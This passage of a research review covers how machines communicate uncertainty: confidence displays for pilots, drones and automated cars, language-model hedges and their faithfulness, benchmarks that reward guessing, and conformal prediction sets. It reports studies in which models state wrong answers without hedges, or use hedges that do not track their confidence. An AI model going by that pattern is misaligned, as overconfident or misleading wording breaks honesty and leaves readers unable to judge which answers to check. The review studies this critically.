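It is also unclear how much attention the display took. Once per session, a piece of equipment on the instrument panel failed, and no pilot in either group noticed. McGuirl and Sarter took this as a sign that the confidence display had not added to the pilots' burden. Price objects that the test could not have detected an added burden, because neither group could have done worse than missing every failure.

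In Price's own experiment, however, participants chose prescription drug plans with a decision aid that reported its confidence in one of several formats, such as numbers, charts or faces. None of the formats improved decisions or changed trust compared with no confidence display. Price suggests that the kind of task matters, because someone comparing many plans on many features may have no attention left for more information, even if it is useful.

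### Cues that appear only when needed

A display that is always visible also depends on the operator looking at it and understanding what it implies. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) tested an alternative with a simulated drone that looked for potholes. At each checkpoint, participants chose whether to let the drone inspect the road or to inspect a photograph themselves. An indicator in the corner of the screen always showed the drone's reliability. After six checkpoints a thunderstorm began, and the drone's accuracy fell from 90% to 50%. The participants' own inspections remained about 86% accurate, so they should have stopped using the drone.

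Participants who had only the indicator inspected 15% of the photographs themselves before the storm and 22% during it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The other groups also received a cue when they kept choosing the drone although their own inspections were likely to be better. The software detected this from their choices, without asking how much they trusted the drone. The most effective cue was a message beside the button, "This choice might not be a good idea." Participants who saw it inspected 63% of the photographs themselves during the storm, compared with 17% before. A warning sign, a falling tone and a cartoon drone with expressive eyes raised the share to only about 40%.

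The group with the written message also distinguished damaged from undamaged road better than the group with no cue. Its overall accuracy was 72%, compared with 60%, but that difference could be due to chance. Of the 194 people who started the experiment, 78 did not get far enough to be included. Okamura and Yamada's *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment* reports a second experiment with 70 people, in which a simple cue also helped those who were using the automation too little.

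These experiments do not separate the timing of a cue from its content. The indicator showed how reliable the drone was, and participants had to compare that with their own ability. The written message gave them the result of that comparison. A permanent message with the same advice might have worked too, but no group in the 2020 experiment received one. The method also requires software that has accuracy estimates for both the machine and the person under current conditions. Okamura and Yamada set the drone's accuracy and designed the photographs so that people would do well on them. They suggest that in practice a trial period could be used to estimate the person's accuracy.

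In *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, Taylor (2022) describes a helmet display for fighter pilots whose aircraft fights at close range under computer control. It showed the computer's assessment of whether the aircraft was on the offensive, neutral or on the defensive. Pilots found this useful, but some wanted to see it only when the aircraft was on the defensive. Taylor also found that the display had to change more slowly than the assessment, which could change several times a second, too fast for a pilot to follow.

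### Earlier warning and its costs in automated cars

In some automated cars, the driver can do other things but must take over when the system reaches its limits. By then the driver may have only a few seconds to look up, understand the traffic and act. An uncertainty display could prepare the driver before the takeover alert.

*Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction* (Beller, Heesen and Vollrath, 2013) tested a symbol of an uncertain face, shown in unclear situations, in a driving simulator. Drivers who saw it had more time left before a collision when the automation failed, and they trusted the automation more. Helldin and colleagues (2013) used seven bars to show how well the system could drive. Drivers who saw the bars took over faster but trusted the automation less, according to the review of earlier work in *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized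 Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026). Both displays made drivers readier to take over but changed trust in opposite directions, so average trust is a poor measure of whether such a display works. A more useful measure is whether drivers pay closer attention when the system is less reliable.

Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2019), in *Automation Transparency*, tested a display of a self-driving car's uncertainty. Their 34 participants sat in a simulated car that drove itself along a motorway for 20 minutes while they searched for shapes on a tablet. Fog made the car's sensors less reliable. One of the two conditions displayed the car's uncertainty as a heartbeat, which rose from 50 beats a minute in clear air to 140 in thick fog, with a red flash at each increase. At the end of the drive, the car signalled the driver to take over, seven seconds before it would have hit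 a stopped vehicle.

Drivers with the display trusted the car less as the fog thickened, and they looked at the road more and at the tablet less. Drivers without the display could see the same fog, but their trust did not change as it thickened. When asked to take over, the two groups reacted about equally fast, but drivers with the display steered less sharply and stayed further from a collision. Their minimum time to impact averaged 2.8 seconds, compared with 1.6 seconds for the others. They seem to have done better because they knew more about the traffic before the request, since they also answered more questions about the traffic correctly when the researchers paused the simulation.

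But drivers with the display spent 12% of the period before the takeover looking at it, which took their eyes off the road as well as the tablet. They completed fewer searches even when the air was clear and the car's uncertainty was at its lowest, and they reported more effort. In a doctoral thesis, Alexander Kunze argues that drivers busy with something else are likely to miss changes on any display they have to look at directly. Displays people can see at the edge of their vision might reduce both problems.

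A separate alert before the takeover request avoids the need for constant checking. Tekkesinoglu and Kunze (2025), in *Investigating factors influencing takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, tested one in an online simulation with 60 people. With the alert, participants felt better prepared and better understood why they had to take over. But it made switching from a very distracting task only modestly easier, and ratings in an online study are weaker evidence than behaviour at the wheel.

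An earlier alert gives people more time but is more likely to be false. *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* (2026) explains that the danger may disappear before it reaches the driver, and that each false alert can make the driver less willing to respond to the next one. A weak early alert followed by a strong late one may limit this effect. Wiczorek and colleagues argue this for staged alarms in general, because a warning that something might happen is not clearly wrong if nothing does, so people may not count it as an error. The early alert still interrupts the driver, though, and a continuous display requires repeated glances. Kunze and colleagues doubt that drivers would keep checking the display over long periods in a car that usually drives safely.

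## How language models put doubt into words and how people read it

A chatbot can express uncertainty in the answer the user is already reading, whereas a driver has to look away from the road to read a display of the car's uncertainty. A *hedge* is a phrase that signals doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but" or "probably". Chatbots can also show a percentage or ask the user a question, but a hedge needs no extra display and fits into any conversation.

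A model's doubt can be lost when its words don't match its confidence or when the reader misinterprets those words. For example, if a model with 60% confidence writes "very likely", the reader may take that to mean 85%.

### Whether hedges match the model's confidence

A model's words are *faithful* when they match its internal confidence, but faithful words can still mislead. For example, a model that gives the same wrong date every time and introduces it with "definitely" is faithful but badly calibrated.

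Earlier tests of faithfulness interpreted hedges as a person would. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, set a lower bar. A model could have a private code in which "perhaps" always goes with 80% confidence. That would confuse most readers, but anyone who knew the code could use it. Liu and Cohan tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions and told them to use at most one hedge per sentence when uncertain. To estimate a model's confidence in a sentence $s$, they collected $K$ more answers to the same question and counted how many contradicted it:

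$$\text{conf}(s) = 1 - \frac{\text{number of answers that contradict } s}{K}$$

They then averaged this confidence over the sentences containing each hedge. If a model used each hedge for a particular level of confidence, "almost certainly" and "possibly" would have clearly different averages.

The models' average confidence was similar from one hedge to another. The standard deviation of these averages was between 8% and 29% of their mean, depending on the model, and 16% for GPT-5. If GPT-5's hedges averaged 70% confidence, a typical hedge would be only about 11 points above or below that. Confidence in individual sentences covered nearly the whole range from 0% to 100%, so the models used the same words for very different levels of doubt.

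The confidence behind a hedge also changed with the kind of question. Someone who learned the average confidence behind each of GPT-5's hedges from one set of questions would misjudge its confidence by 11 points on new questions from that set and by 26 points on a different set. For GPT-5 and several other models, the same hedge tended to go with higher confidence on sets where the model was more accurate, so "probably" can signal more confidence on an easy topic than on a hard one.

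Most models ranked their hedges in a similar order across sets, but much of that agreement came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged ones, the average rank correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for the open model Qwen3-32B. A reader can therefore learn something from the presence of a hedge, but not much from the choice of phrase. Larger models used hedges more consistently but did not separate one hedge from another more clearly. The researchers also tried telling the models in a prompt that they are good at sensing their own uncertainty. Earlier work had found that this brings models' hedges closer to human usage, but here it made the averages even more alike.

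These results depend on measuring a model's confidence by how consistently it repeats an answer. If a model always makes the same mistake, a hedge on that answer would count as unfaithful by this measure, even though it would help the reader.

*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) avoided this problem by giving nine language models the probabilities to describe. These came as simulated predictions, each a list of 100 estimates of the chance of an event such as a flood. For each prediction, the models chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the prediction was. A score from 0 to 1 measured how consistently a model used stronger phrases for higher values, with a penalty for phrases it never used.

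GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood, and its phrases closely matched experts' definitions. For certainty it scored only 0.37, and no model exceeded 0.40. The models mostly chose "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain". Giving them summary figures instead of having them calculate these did not help, so Cerda-Mardini and colleagues concluded that the models had trouble choosing the words, not doing the arithmetic.

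But the certainty test may be too harsh. Even for the least certain predictions, the estimates had a standard deviation of at most about seven percentage points. It was reasonable not to call any of them "completely uncertain", but the score penalised a model for never using the phrase. When the researchers compared the phrases with the spread of the estimates instead of the parameter used to generate them, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57. The likelihood result is clearer and shows that a recent model can turn a known probability into suitable words, although a model doesn't receive its own confidence in an answer as a list of numbers.

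### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The disagreement shows how little information the model had about the date, but none of the answers contained a hedge.

Part of the explanation lies in the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn from examples, but birthdays do not. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, Kalai and colleagues predict that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage, even if the data contain no errors. Later training could still teach the model to answer "I don't know".

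Developers judge models largely by tests that discourage admitting doubt. Most popular tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average by guessing and zero by declining, so it scores highest by always guessing. For example, guessing a random date for a birthday it doesn't know earns it 1/365 of a point on average.

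Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give an example from SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors. But o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy, so developers who choose models by accuracy would prefer the one that guesses.

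A penalty for errors changes the calculation. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one costs $L$ points, guessing beats declining when

$$p - (1-p)L > 0, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

The model should answer only when its confidence is above 50% if a wrong answer loses one point, above 75% if it loses three, and above 90% if it loses nine. Deciding when to act on an alarm involves the same kind of trade-off.

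Kalai and colleagues stated equivalent scoring rules in the questions they gave to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models declined more often as the penalty for errors rose, but not often enough. With penalties of three and nine points, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question. Telling a model the penalty does not help much if the model overestimates its chance of being right.

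The exam analogy better explains why models fail to say "I don't know" than why they fail to hedge. A grader can give full marks to "I'm not sure, but 30 September" if the date is right, so hedging need not lower a model's score. It doesn't raise the score either, so these tests give developers no reason to prefer a model that hedges in the right places. They do discourage a vaguer but more honest answer, such as "sometime in autumn", when the question asks for a date.

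Changing the rewards during training can make models decline more questions. The method in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives one point for a right answer or an expression of uncertainty, and zero for a wrong answer. A model could earn full marks by declining every question, but the trained model declined only 55.2% of questions on the PopQA test and 27.5% on GPQA. According to the paper, keeping the answers it is confident in and declining the rest lets the model earn the reward with the smallest change in behaviour. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes an adjustable reward for "I don't know". Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, especially in larger models.

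These methods teach a model when to decline to answer, but not when to say "probably" rather than "almost certainly". A reader may prefer an uncertain answer they can check to no answer.

### What a developer's ranking leaves open

How much doubt a model should express is partly up to its developer. According to Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, the company specifies only "a vague ranking" that puts a correct answer first, no answer second, and a wrong answer last.

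That ranking rules out scoring "I don't know" the same as a mistake, as most tests do. But it doesn't determine whether a model with 60% confidence should answer. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, "no answer" can be worth anything in between. At 0.1, the model should answer whenever its confidence is above 10%, while at 0.9 it should answer only when its confidence is above 90%.

The right value depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for an elevator. They propose that tests state the penalty for a wrong answer to each question, so that developers can see whether a model adjusts to it. Outside a test, the model has to infer how harmful an error would be, or the operator has to tell it.

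A three-way ranking also has no separate category for a hedged answer. If the model gives the wrong limit for the elevator but adds "I'm not sure, check the plate inside", the reader has a good chance of avoiding harm. How much the hedge helps depends on how the reader interprets it.

### What "likely" means to people and to GPT-4o

Since at least the 1960s, psychologists have studied how people interpret words for probability by asking participants to give each phrase a probability, a range of probabilities or a rating on a scale. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, combined several of these studies, starting with a 1967 study by Lichtenstein and Newman, into a table of 115 phrases with an average of 336 ratings per phrase.

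The researchers then estimated what the same phrases mean when GPT-4o uses them. They collected its answers to science questions and fitted a probability to each phrase based on how often the answers containing it were right.

| Phrase | Average meaning to people | Fitted meaning for GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| absolutely certain | 92% | 100% |
| almost certain | 92% | 68% |
| very likely | 85% | 36% |
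| sure | 83% | 84% |
| likely | 66% | 0% |
| I think | 63% | 71% |

GPT-4o's answers with "sure" were right about as often as people take the word to mean, but its answers with "very likely" were right far less often than that phrase suggests, so readers would be far too confident in them. Answers with "I think" were more reliable than those with "very likely", though readers would expect the opposite.

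The exact figures for GPT-4o deserve less weight than the general pattern. The fit used 300 questions from each dataset, and Duan and colleagues warn that values for rare phrases can be unstable. The 0% for "likely" is very unlikely to mean that GPT-4o is always wrong when it uses the word.

Interpreting models' words by their usual human meanings still separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. The exception was GPT-4o on school mathematics, where the AUC was 0.41, so its more confident wording tended to go with wrong answers. Fitting the meanings to the model raised this to about 0.6. Software could use these fitted meanings to convert hedges into better probabilities, but ordinary readers don't have access to them.

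Averages also hide disagreement between people. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues cite research showing that people differ widely in how they interpret the same phrase, and that expert panels and the public differ as well. A model can therefore follow the experts' definitions, as GPT-5.4 did, and still leave many readers with the wrong probability. Adding more hedges doesn't always make the meaning clearer. According to earlier work that Duan and colleagues cite, people tend to average several hedges in one statement into a middle value.

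### What readers infer from an ordinary answer

Many answers contain no hedge, so readers have to judge them from the explanation. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people do this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. At the University of California, Irvine, they showed 301 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o. Each participant saw 40 questions with the model's answers, usually with an explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

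Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates of whether an answer was correct had an AUC of 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal confidence. Most of the models' useful information about which answers to doubt did not reach the readers.

Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. This may be partly because the researchers chose similar numbers of questions at different levels of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. People used to better answers from chatbots would overestimate accuracy on this selection. The selection doesn't explain why participants were so bad at telling right answers from wrong ones.

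In a second experiment, the researchers had the models begin with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", regardless of their internal confidence. They also varied the length of the explanations. Long ones typically had 64 to 115 words and short ones 24 to 34, while a third version had only a sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]".

Readers were more confident when the wording was more confident, with "somewhat sure" falling between the other two phrases. Their confidence also rose with the length of the explanation, even though longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the single sentence, a difference that could be due to chance. A long explanation can therefore undo some of the effect of an opening hedge such as "I am not sure".

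Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a model with faithful hedges by keeping only the cases in which the wording matched the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" on a low-confidence answer. With these explanations, readers' estimates were closer to the models' true accuracy and separated right answers from wrong ones better than with ordinary explanations. In its announcement of the study, UC Irvine (2025) reported that developers can train models to give such explanations. The experiment shows that faithful hedges would help readers, but the researchers chose the wording themselves. Liu and Cohan's later results suggest that models still don't reliably match their wording to their confidence on their own.

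Better estimates did not lead to better answers. In the multiple-choice part, participants also answered each question themselves after seeing the model's answer. The researchers had told them to use both that answer and their own knowledge. Participants agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. As in the income-prediction experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, people who recognised a doubtful answer did not have a better one to give.

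### "I'm not sure, but" in medical answers

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 participants eight yes-or-no medical questions that most people would not know the answer to, and let them use any source. One group worked without AI. The other three saw answers with links to sources from a fictional AI search engine. These answers came from Microsoft's Copilot, and the researchers chose the questions so that half the answers were wrong.

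One of the three AI groups saw no hedges. In the second group, half the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". In the third, half began with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The answers were otherwise the same. The averages below are estimates from a statistical model.

| | No AI | No hedges | "I'm not sure, but" | "It's not clear, but" |
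|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the AI's | 58% | 81% | 75% | 78% |
| Final answers that were right | 74% | 64% | 73% | 68% |
| Did their own internet search | 93% | 19% | 27% | 23% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1 to 5) | – | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
| Belief that the AI is trustworthy (1 to 5) | – | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 |
| Willingness to use the AI (1 to 5) | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

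Compared with no hedges, the first-person version significantly reduced agreement with the AI, confidence in its answers and willingness to use it, and it increased accuracy. The impersonal version produced smaller changes in the same directions for agreement, confidence and accuracy, but these could be due to chance. Neither version changed how trustworthy people thought the AI was. The two versions differed significantly only in willingness to use the AI, so the experiment doesn't show that first-person wording leads to better answers than impersonal wording.

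The group without AI had the highest accuracy, mainly because nearly all of them searched for the answer. The AI's answers led people to search less. Some participants who saw hedges wrote that they had searched or opened the links when the AI seemed unsure. Within the first-person group, people searched on their own more often when an answer was hedged than when it wasn't.

The hedges improved participants' accuracy even though Kim and colleagues had assigned them at random, which made a hedged answer as likely to be right as an unhedged one. An exploratory analysis shows how often participants' final answers were right in each case.

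| AI's answer | Wording of hedge | Right without the hedge | Right with the hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | "I'm not sure, but" | 92.2% | 89.2% |
| right | "It's not clear, but" | 94.8% | 83.1% |
| wrong | "I'm not sure, but" | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| wrong | "It's not clear, but" | 32.8% | 48.0% |

Hedges made people reject some right answers and catch more wrong ones. The second effect was larger, and with an AI that was wrong half the time, the result was a net gain. A more accurate AI would give people fewer errors to catch and more right answers to lose. If the AI is right on a fraction $a$ of questions, a random first-person hedge changes accuracy by about

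$$8.4(1-a) - 3.0a$$

percentage points. This is positive only while $a$ is below about 74%. For the impersonal hedge, the same calculation gives 57%. These are rough figures, because they assume that people would react in the same way to a more accurate AI. But they show why an experiment with a poor AI can't justify adding hedges at random to a good one. With a good AI, the hedges have to fall mainly on wrong answers.

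The two wordings may also affect people differently. When the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, participants who saw impersonal hedges on other answers did about as badly (32.8%) as the group that never saw hedges (33.0%). Those who saw first-person hedges did better (43.6%), which suggests that they had become warier of the AI in general. One of them called it "very non-committal in its answers". They also more often attributed the hedges to the AI's own limits (21% compared with 7%), while the impersonal group more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question. The researchers had not originally planned this analysis, and the comparison across groups uses estimates from separate statistical models. If the pattern holds, impersonal wording would suit an AI whose hedges are accurate, because it makes people doubt the hedged answers without making them less willing to use the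 rest.

Most participants took the hedges as a sign that the AI had trouble with the question. A few gave other explanations, such as the company wanting to avoid liability. A reader who thinks the hedges are there to avoid liability has no reason to check a hedged answer more carefully than any other.

### Hedges and standing notices

Developers also give users general warnings against accepting a model's output uncritically, such as a standing notice that the system can make mistakes. Such a notice is easy to provide, needs no estimate of confidence and is always true. But it is the same for every answer, so it can't show people which answers to check. The overall reliability figure that McGuirl and Sarter gave to one group of pilots had the same limitation.

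Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, of which 20 are wrong, and the reader has time to check 20. A reader who has only a general notice that the chatbot can make mistakes must choose at random and will find about four errors. If the chatbot hedges on 20 answers and ten of those are wrong, a reader who checks the hedged answers will find ten errors. If the hedges are unrelated to the errors, that reader will find only about four.

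Users may also overlook information that appears beside the answer or in introductory material, which is partly why Kim and colleagues chose to study hedges. Repetition could make this worse, because someone who has seen the same notice on dozens of correct answers may stop reading it, as people stop responding to alarms that are usually false. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Steyvers and colleagues compared hedges with a standing notice, so the size of the difference is unknown.

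When a system hedges on some answers, readers may assume the others are safe, a risk that a standing notice does not carry. In the medical experiment, half of the unhedged answers were wrong, yet one participant wrote, "If the AI seemed confident I assumed he was correct most of the time". In the example with 100 answers, ten of the 80 unhedged answers are wrong, and the standing notice is the only warning that covers them.

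## Percentages, labels, charts and lists of possible answers

Readers disagree about what a confidence percentage measures, even though it looks more exact than "very likely". For *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues interviewed eight regular chatbot users and showed them designs with a confidence rating, such as 85%, under a medical answer. Some read the figure as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was right, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked the answer. Several switched between interpretations during the interview.

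Suppose 85% appears under an answer that makes 20 statements about a medicine.

| Reading of "85%" | What it implies about the answer |
|---|---|
| Chance that the answer is right | There is a 15% chance that it is wrong |
| Share of the answer that is right | 17 statements are right and 3 are wrong |
| Share that comes from the source | 17 statements match the source, which may itself be wrong |
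| The AI has checked the answer | The reader doesn't need to check it |

Someone who takes a score to mean that three statements are wrong will look for them, while someone who takes it to mean that the AI has checked the answer has no reason to look. Warren and colleagues suggest that developers explain what the score represents or how the system calculates it. *Calibration through the Lens of Interpretability* (2024) warns that a score without a clear explanation may do more harm than no score, for example when a high score creates false certainty.

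A display can also explain a figure by expressing it as counts of similar cases. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, tested a display stating that, out of 100 similar samples, the AI would call 72 benign, and 51 of those 72 would really be benign. This makes it clearer what the figure refers to, but the reader has to take in three numbers instead of one. According to Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, the evidence that such frequencies work better than percentages is inconclusive.

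### Ratings on a single chatbot answer

Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 American adults who used chatbots at least once a month. For health advice, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident, compared with 59% for everyday information. But asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways of checking an answer. People more often searched online or looked at the chatbot's sources.

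In an experiment with 5,151 people, the researchers then tested how ratings affect readers. Each participant saw a screenshot of one answer, which was about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer came with one of the following:

- no rating or sources
- a label for high or low confidence
- the same rating in a more prominent speech bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
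- icons for the answer's sources
- source icons and a sentence that expressed high or low confidence

Both right and wrong answers appeared with high and low ratings, so the ratings could not help anyone find errors. The experiment shows only how strongly people respond to the ratings.

Participants rated high-confidence answers as only slightly more accurate than low-confidence ones. On a scale from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate), the averages were 3.77 and 3.62. Participants thought even low-confidence answers were more likely accurate than not. The gap between the two averages did not differ significantly between formats.

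The format had a small effect on trust. Trust was highest with the label and lowest with the percentage, a difference of about 0.13 standard deviations, although most interviewees had said they preferred percentages. As with the displays in automated cars, more trust is not necessarily better.

After the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, the differences between formats disappeared, and people trusted right answers more than wrong ones by almost two standard deviations. Confidence ratings can still be useful, because outside an experiment people usually have to decide before they find out whether an answer is right.

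Participants were more sceptical about the medical answers, rating their accuracy 3.60, compared with about 3.74 for the other two topics. Warren and colleagues suggest that high or low ratings also had less effect on medical answers, perhaps because people follow their intuition when the stakes are high. Their analysis of perceived accuracy does not support this, since the effect did not differ significantly between topics. A simpler explanation for the scepticism may be that every medical answer, unlike the others, ended by telling the reader to consult a healthcare professional.

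Participants saw only one answer and had no decision to make, so they had little reason to think about the rating. Other experiments have tested whether an estimate improves people's decisions.

### Numbers, charts and coloured lights

*Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments with preregistered hypotheses. In the first, 445 people made 40 predictions each from census, credit or school records, such as whether a student would pass a class. One group had no AI, one saw the AI's prediction, and one saw the prediction with a chart of its uncertainty. Participants learned the right answer after each decision.

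The AI's predictions made people much more accurate. The uncertainty chart added a further gain about a quarter as large, which was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). People's self-confidence matched their accuracy best when they saw the chart. Only seven of the 148 people with the chart and two of the 150 with only the prediction did better than the AI itself.

The result differs from that of Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, whose 72 participants gained no accuracy from seeing an AI's confidence. Marusich and colleagues had more participants and used the true answers to make sure their uncertainty estimates were good. A deployed system doesn't have the true answers for new cases, so its estimates may be less useful.

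In the second experiment, 600 people did the same tasks with one of four charts. Each chart used either a needle or a group of dots, and showed either a single estimate or a range of estimates. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the charts, although the researchers had expected people to do better with a range, especially when dots showed its shape. The result fits Price's experiment on choosing drug plans, in which the format of a confidence display also made no difference.

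Experiments with image-recognition software gave mixed results. *Communicating Uncertain Information from Deep Learning Models in Human Machine Teams* (Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which 286 people named the subjects of 24 photographs. Adding a bar from 0 to 100% to the AI's suggestions did not significantly improve their accuracy. In *Combining Uncertainty Information With AI Recommendations Supports Calibration With Domain Knowledge* (2023), Subramanian and colleagues showed probabilities as both numbers and graphics, and accuracy improved. The numbers may have helped, but the second experiment also differed in design and used pictures of plants and animals.

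Markus and colleagues compared decimal numbers with traffic lights. They asked 104 people to choose the right reply to each of ten customer emails. An AI ranked eight possible replies and gave each either a score between 0 and 1 or a coloured light. For two of the emails, the AI ranked the right reply second.

| | First email | Second email |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the wrong reply, ranked first | 0.50 (yellow) | 0.57 (yellow) |
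| Score of the right reply, ranked second | 0.24 (red) | 0.43 (yellow) |
| People who chose correctly with numbers | 96% | 66% |
| People who chose correctly with lights | 84% | 88% |

Markus and colleagues suggest that the red light discouraged people from choosing the right reply to the first email, while two yellow lights led them to compare the replies to the second email. If so, the effect of the lights depended on where the researchers had set the boundary between red and yellow.

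But these were only two of the ten emails, and one may have been harder. People with numbers did much better on the first email, although its scores favoured the wrong reply more strongly, so the content of the emails may have mattered more than the scores. Over all ten, people chose correctly about equally often with numbers (92%) and lights (91%), and they did not find the lights significantly less demanding.

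A display can also combine formats. In *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (2026), participants used a chart of the forecast risk and a label for the forecaster's confidence to decide whether to turn off an electrical circuit. When the risk was 25%, people were generally more likely to turn the circuit off if confidence was labelled "low" than if it was labelled "high". When the risk was 50% or 75%, they were less likely to. This is reasonable, since low confidence is a reason to give the forecast less weight. But people did not respond consistently to "medium", and adding symbols to the labels made no meaningful difference.

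More information about uncertainty can also make people less confident in their decisions. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), experts were less confident when they saw a forecast's uncertainty than when they saw only the forecast. Their confidence was not significantly related to how well they did, so the drop does not show that their decisions got worse.

### How a prediction set works

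A *prediction set* is a list of possible answers built to contain the true one with a stated probability. Unlike a percentage beside one answer, it shows what else the answer might be. The usual method, *conformal prediction*, uses the model's past errors to set the length of the list. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the common version of this method.

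Suppose a model looks at photographs of skin and gives a probability to each of three diagnoses: a mole, a melanoma (a dangerous cancer) or a keratosis (a harmless growth). The developer wants lists that contain the true diagnosis 90% of the time, and has 19 past cases with known diagnoses that were not in the training data. For each past case, the developer calculates an error score from the probability $p$ that the model gave to the true diagnosis:

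$$s = 1 - p$$

The score is high when the model thought the true diagnosis was unlikely. The developer then sorts the $n$ scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where $\alpha$ is the acceptable error rate and the brackets mean rounding up. Here $k$ is 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the 18th score is 0.80, the model gave the true diagnosis a probability of at least 20% in 18 of the 19 past cases. The software therefore lists every diagnosis with a probability of at least 20% for new patients.

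| Patient | Mole | Melanoma | Keratosis | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 5% | 3% | mole |
| B | 55% | 30% | 15% | mole, melanoma |
| C | 40% | 35% | 25% | mole, melanoma, keratosis |

The list gets longer as the model becomes less certain. The method works because, if a new patient comes from the same population as the 19 earlier ones, the new patient's score is equally likely to land in any position when all 20 scores are put in order. There is therefore an 18 in 20 chance that it is among the lowest 18, in which case the list contains the true diagnosis.

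This reasoning doesn't require the model's probabilities to be calibrated. If the model is overconfident, some of the past cases will have high error scores, which makes the lists longer. But the new patients have to resemble the past ones, so at a hospital with different patients or cameras, the lists may contain the right answer less than 90% of the time.

### What the 90% covers

The 90% is an average over cases, so it may not hold for the patient the doctor is seeing. Suppose the lists contain the true diagnosis for 95% of 800 patients with common conditions but only 70% of 200 patients with rare ones. The lists then meet the target, because they contain the true diagnosis for 900 of the 1,000 patients (760 plus 140), but they omit it for 30% of the patients with rare conditions.

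Hullman and colleagues found that some applied papers wrongly describe these lists as giving personalised measures of uncertainty. The wording shown to users can give the same wrong impression. In an experiment reported in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024), participants saw lists introduced with the words "There is a 92% probability the answer is one of". The 92% was the average for the whole task, but a reader would naturally apply it to the item on the screen.

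The 90% is also an average over the different sets of past cases the developer could have collected. With only 19 cases, there is about an 8% chance that the lists will contain the true diagnosis less than 80% of the time. This risk shrinks as the number of cases grows. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that inexperienced clinicians may use too few cases because the guarantee holds, on average, for any number of them.

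A list also doesn't show how likely each answer on it is, or how likely the missing ones are. Patient A's list contains only "mole", although the model gives melanoma a 5% chance. If that figure is accurate, one in 20 such patients has cancer, and a doctor might well order a test. The 20% cutoff is based on the model's past errors and doesn't account for the harm a missed melanoma would do.

### How people use the lists

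Cresswell and colleagues compared conformal lists with lists that always contained the model's top three answers. They gave each of 450 people one of three tasks: recognising objects in briefly shown photographs, choosing the emotion in an online comment, or deciding what kind of thing a name referred to. Each person had conformal lists, top-three lists or no help. Both kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often, but the conformal lists were shorter, averaging 1.7 to 2.5 answers.

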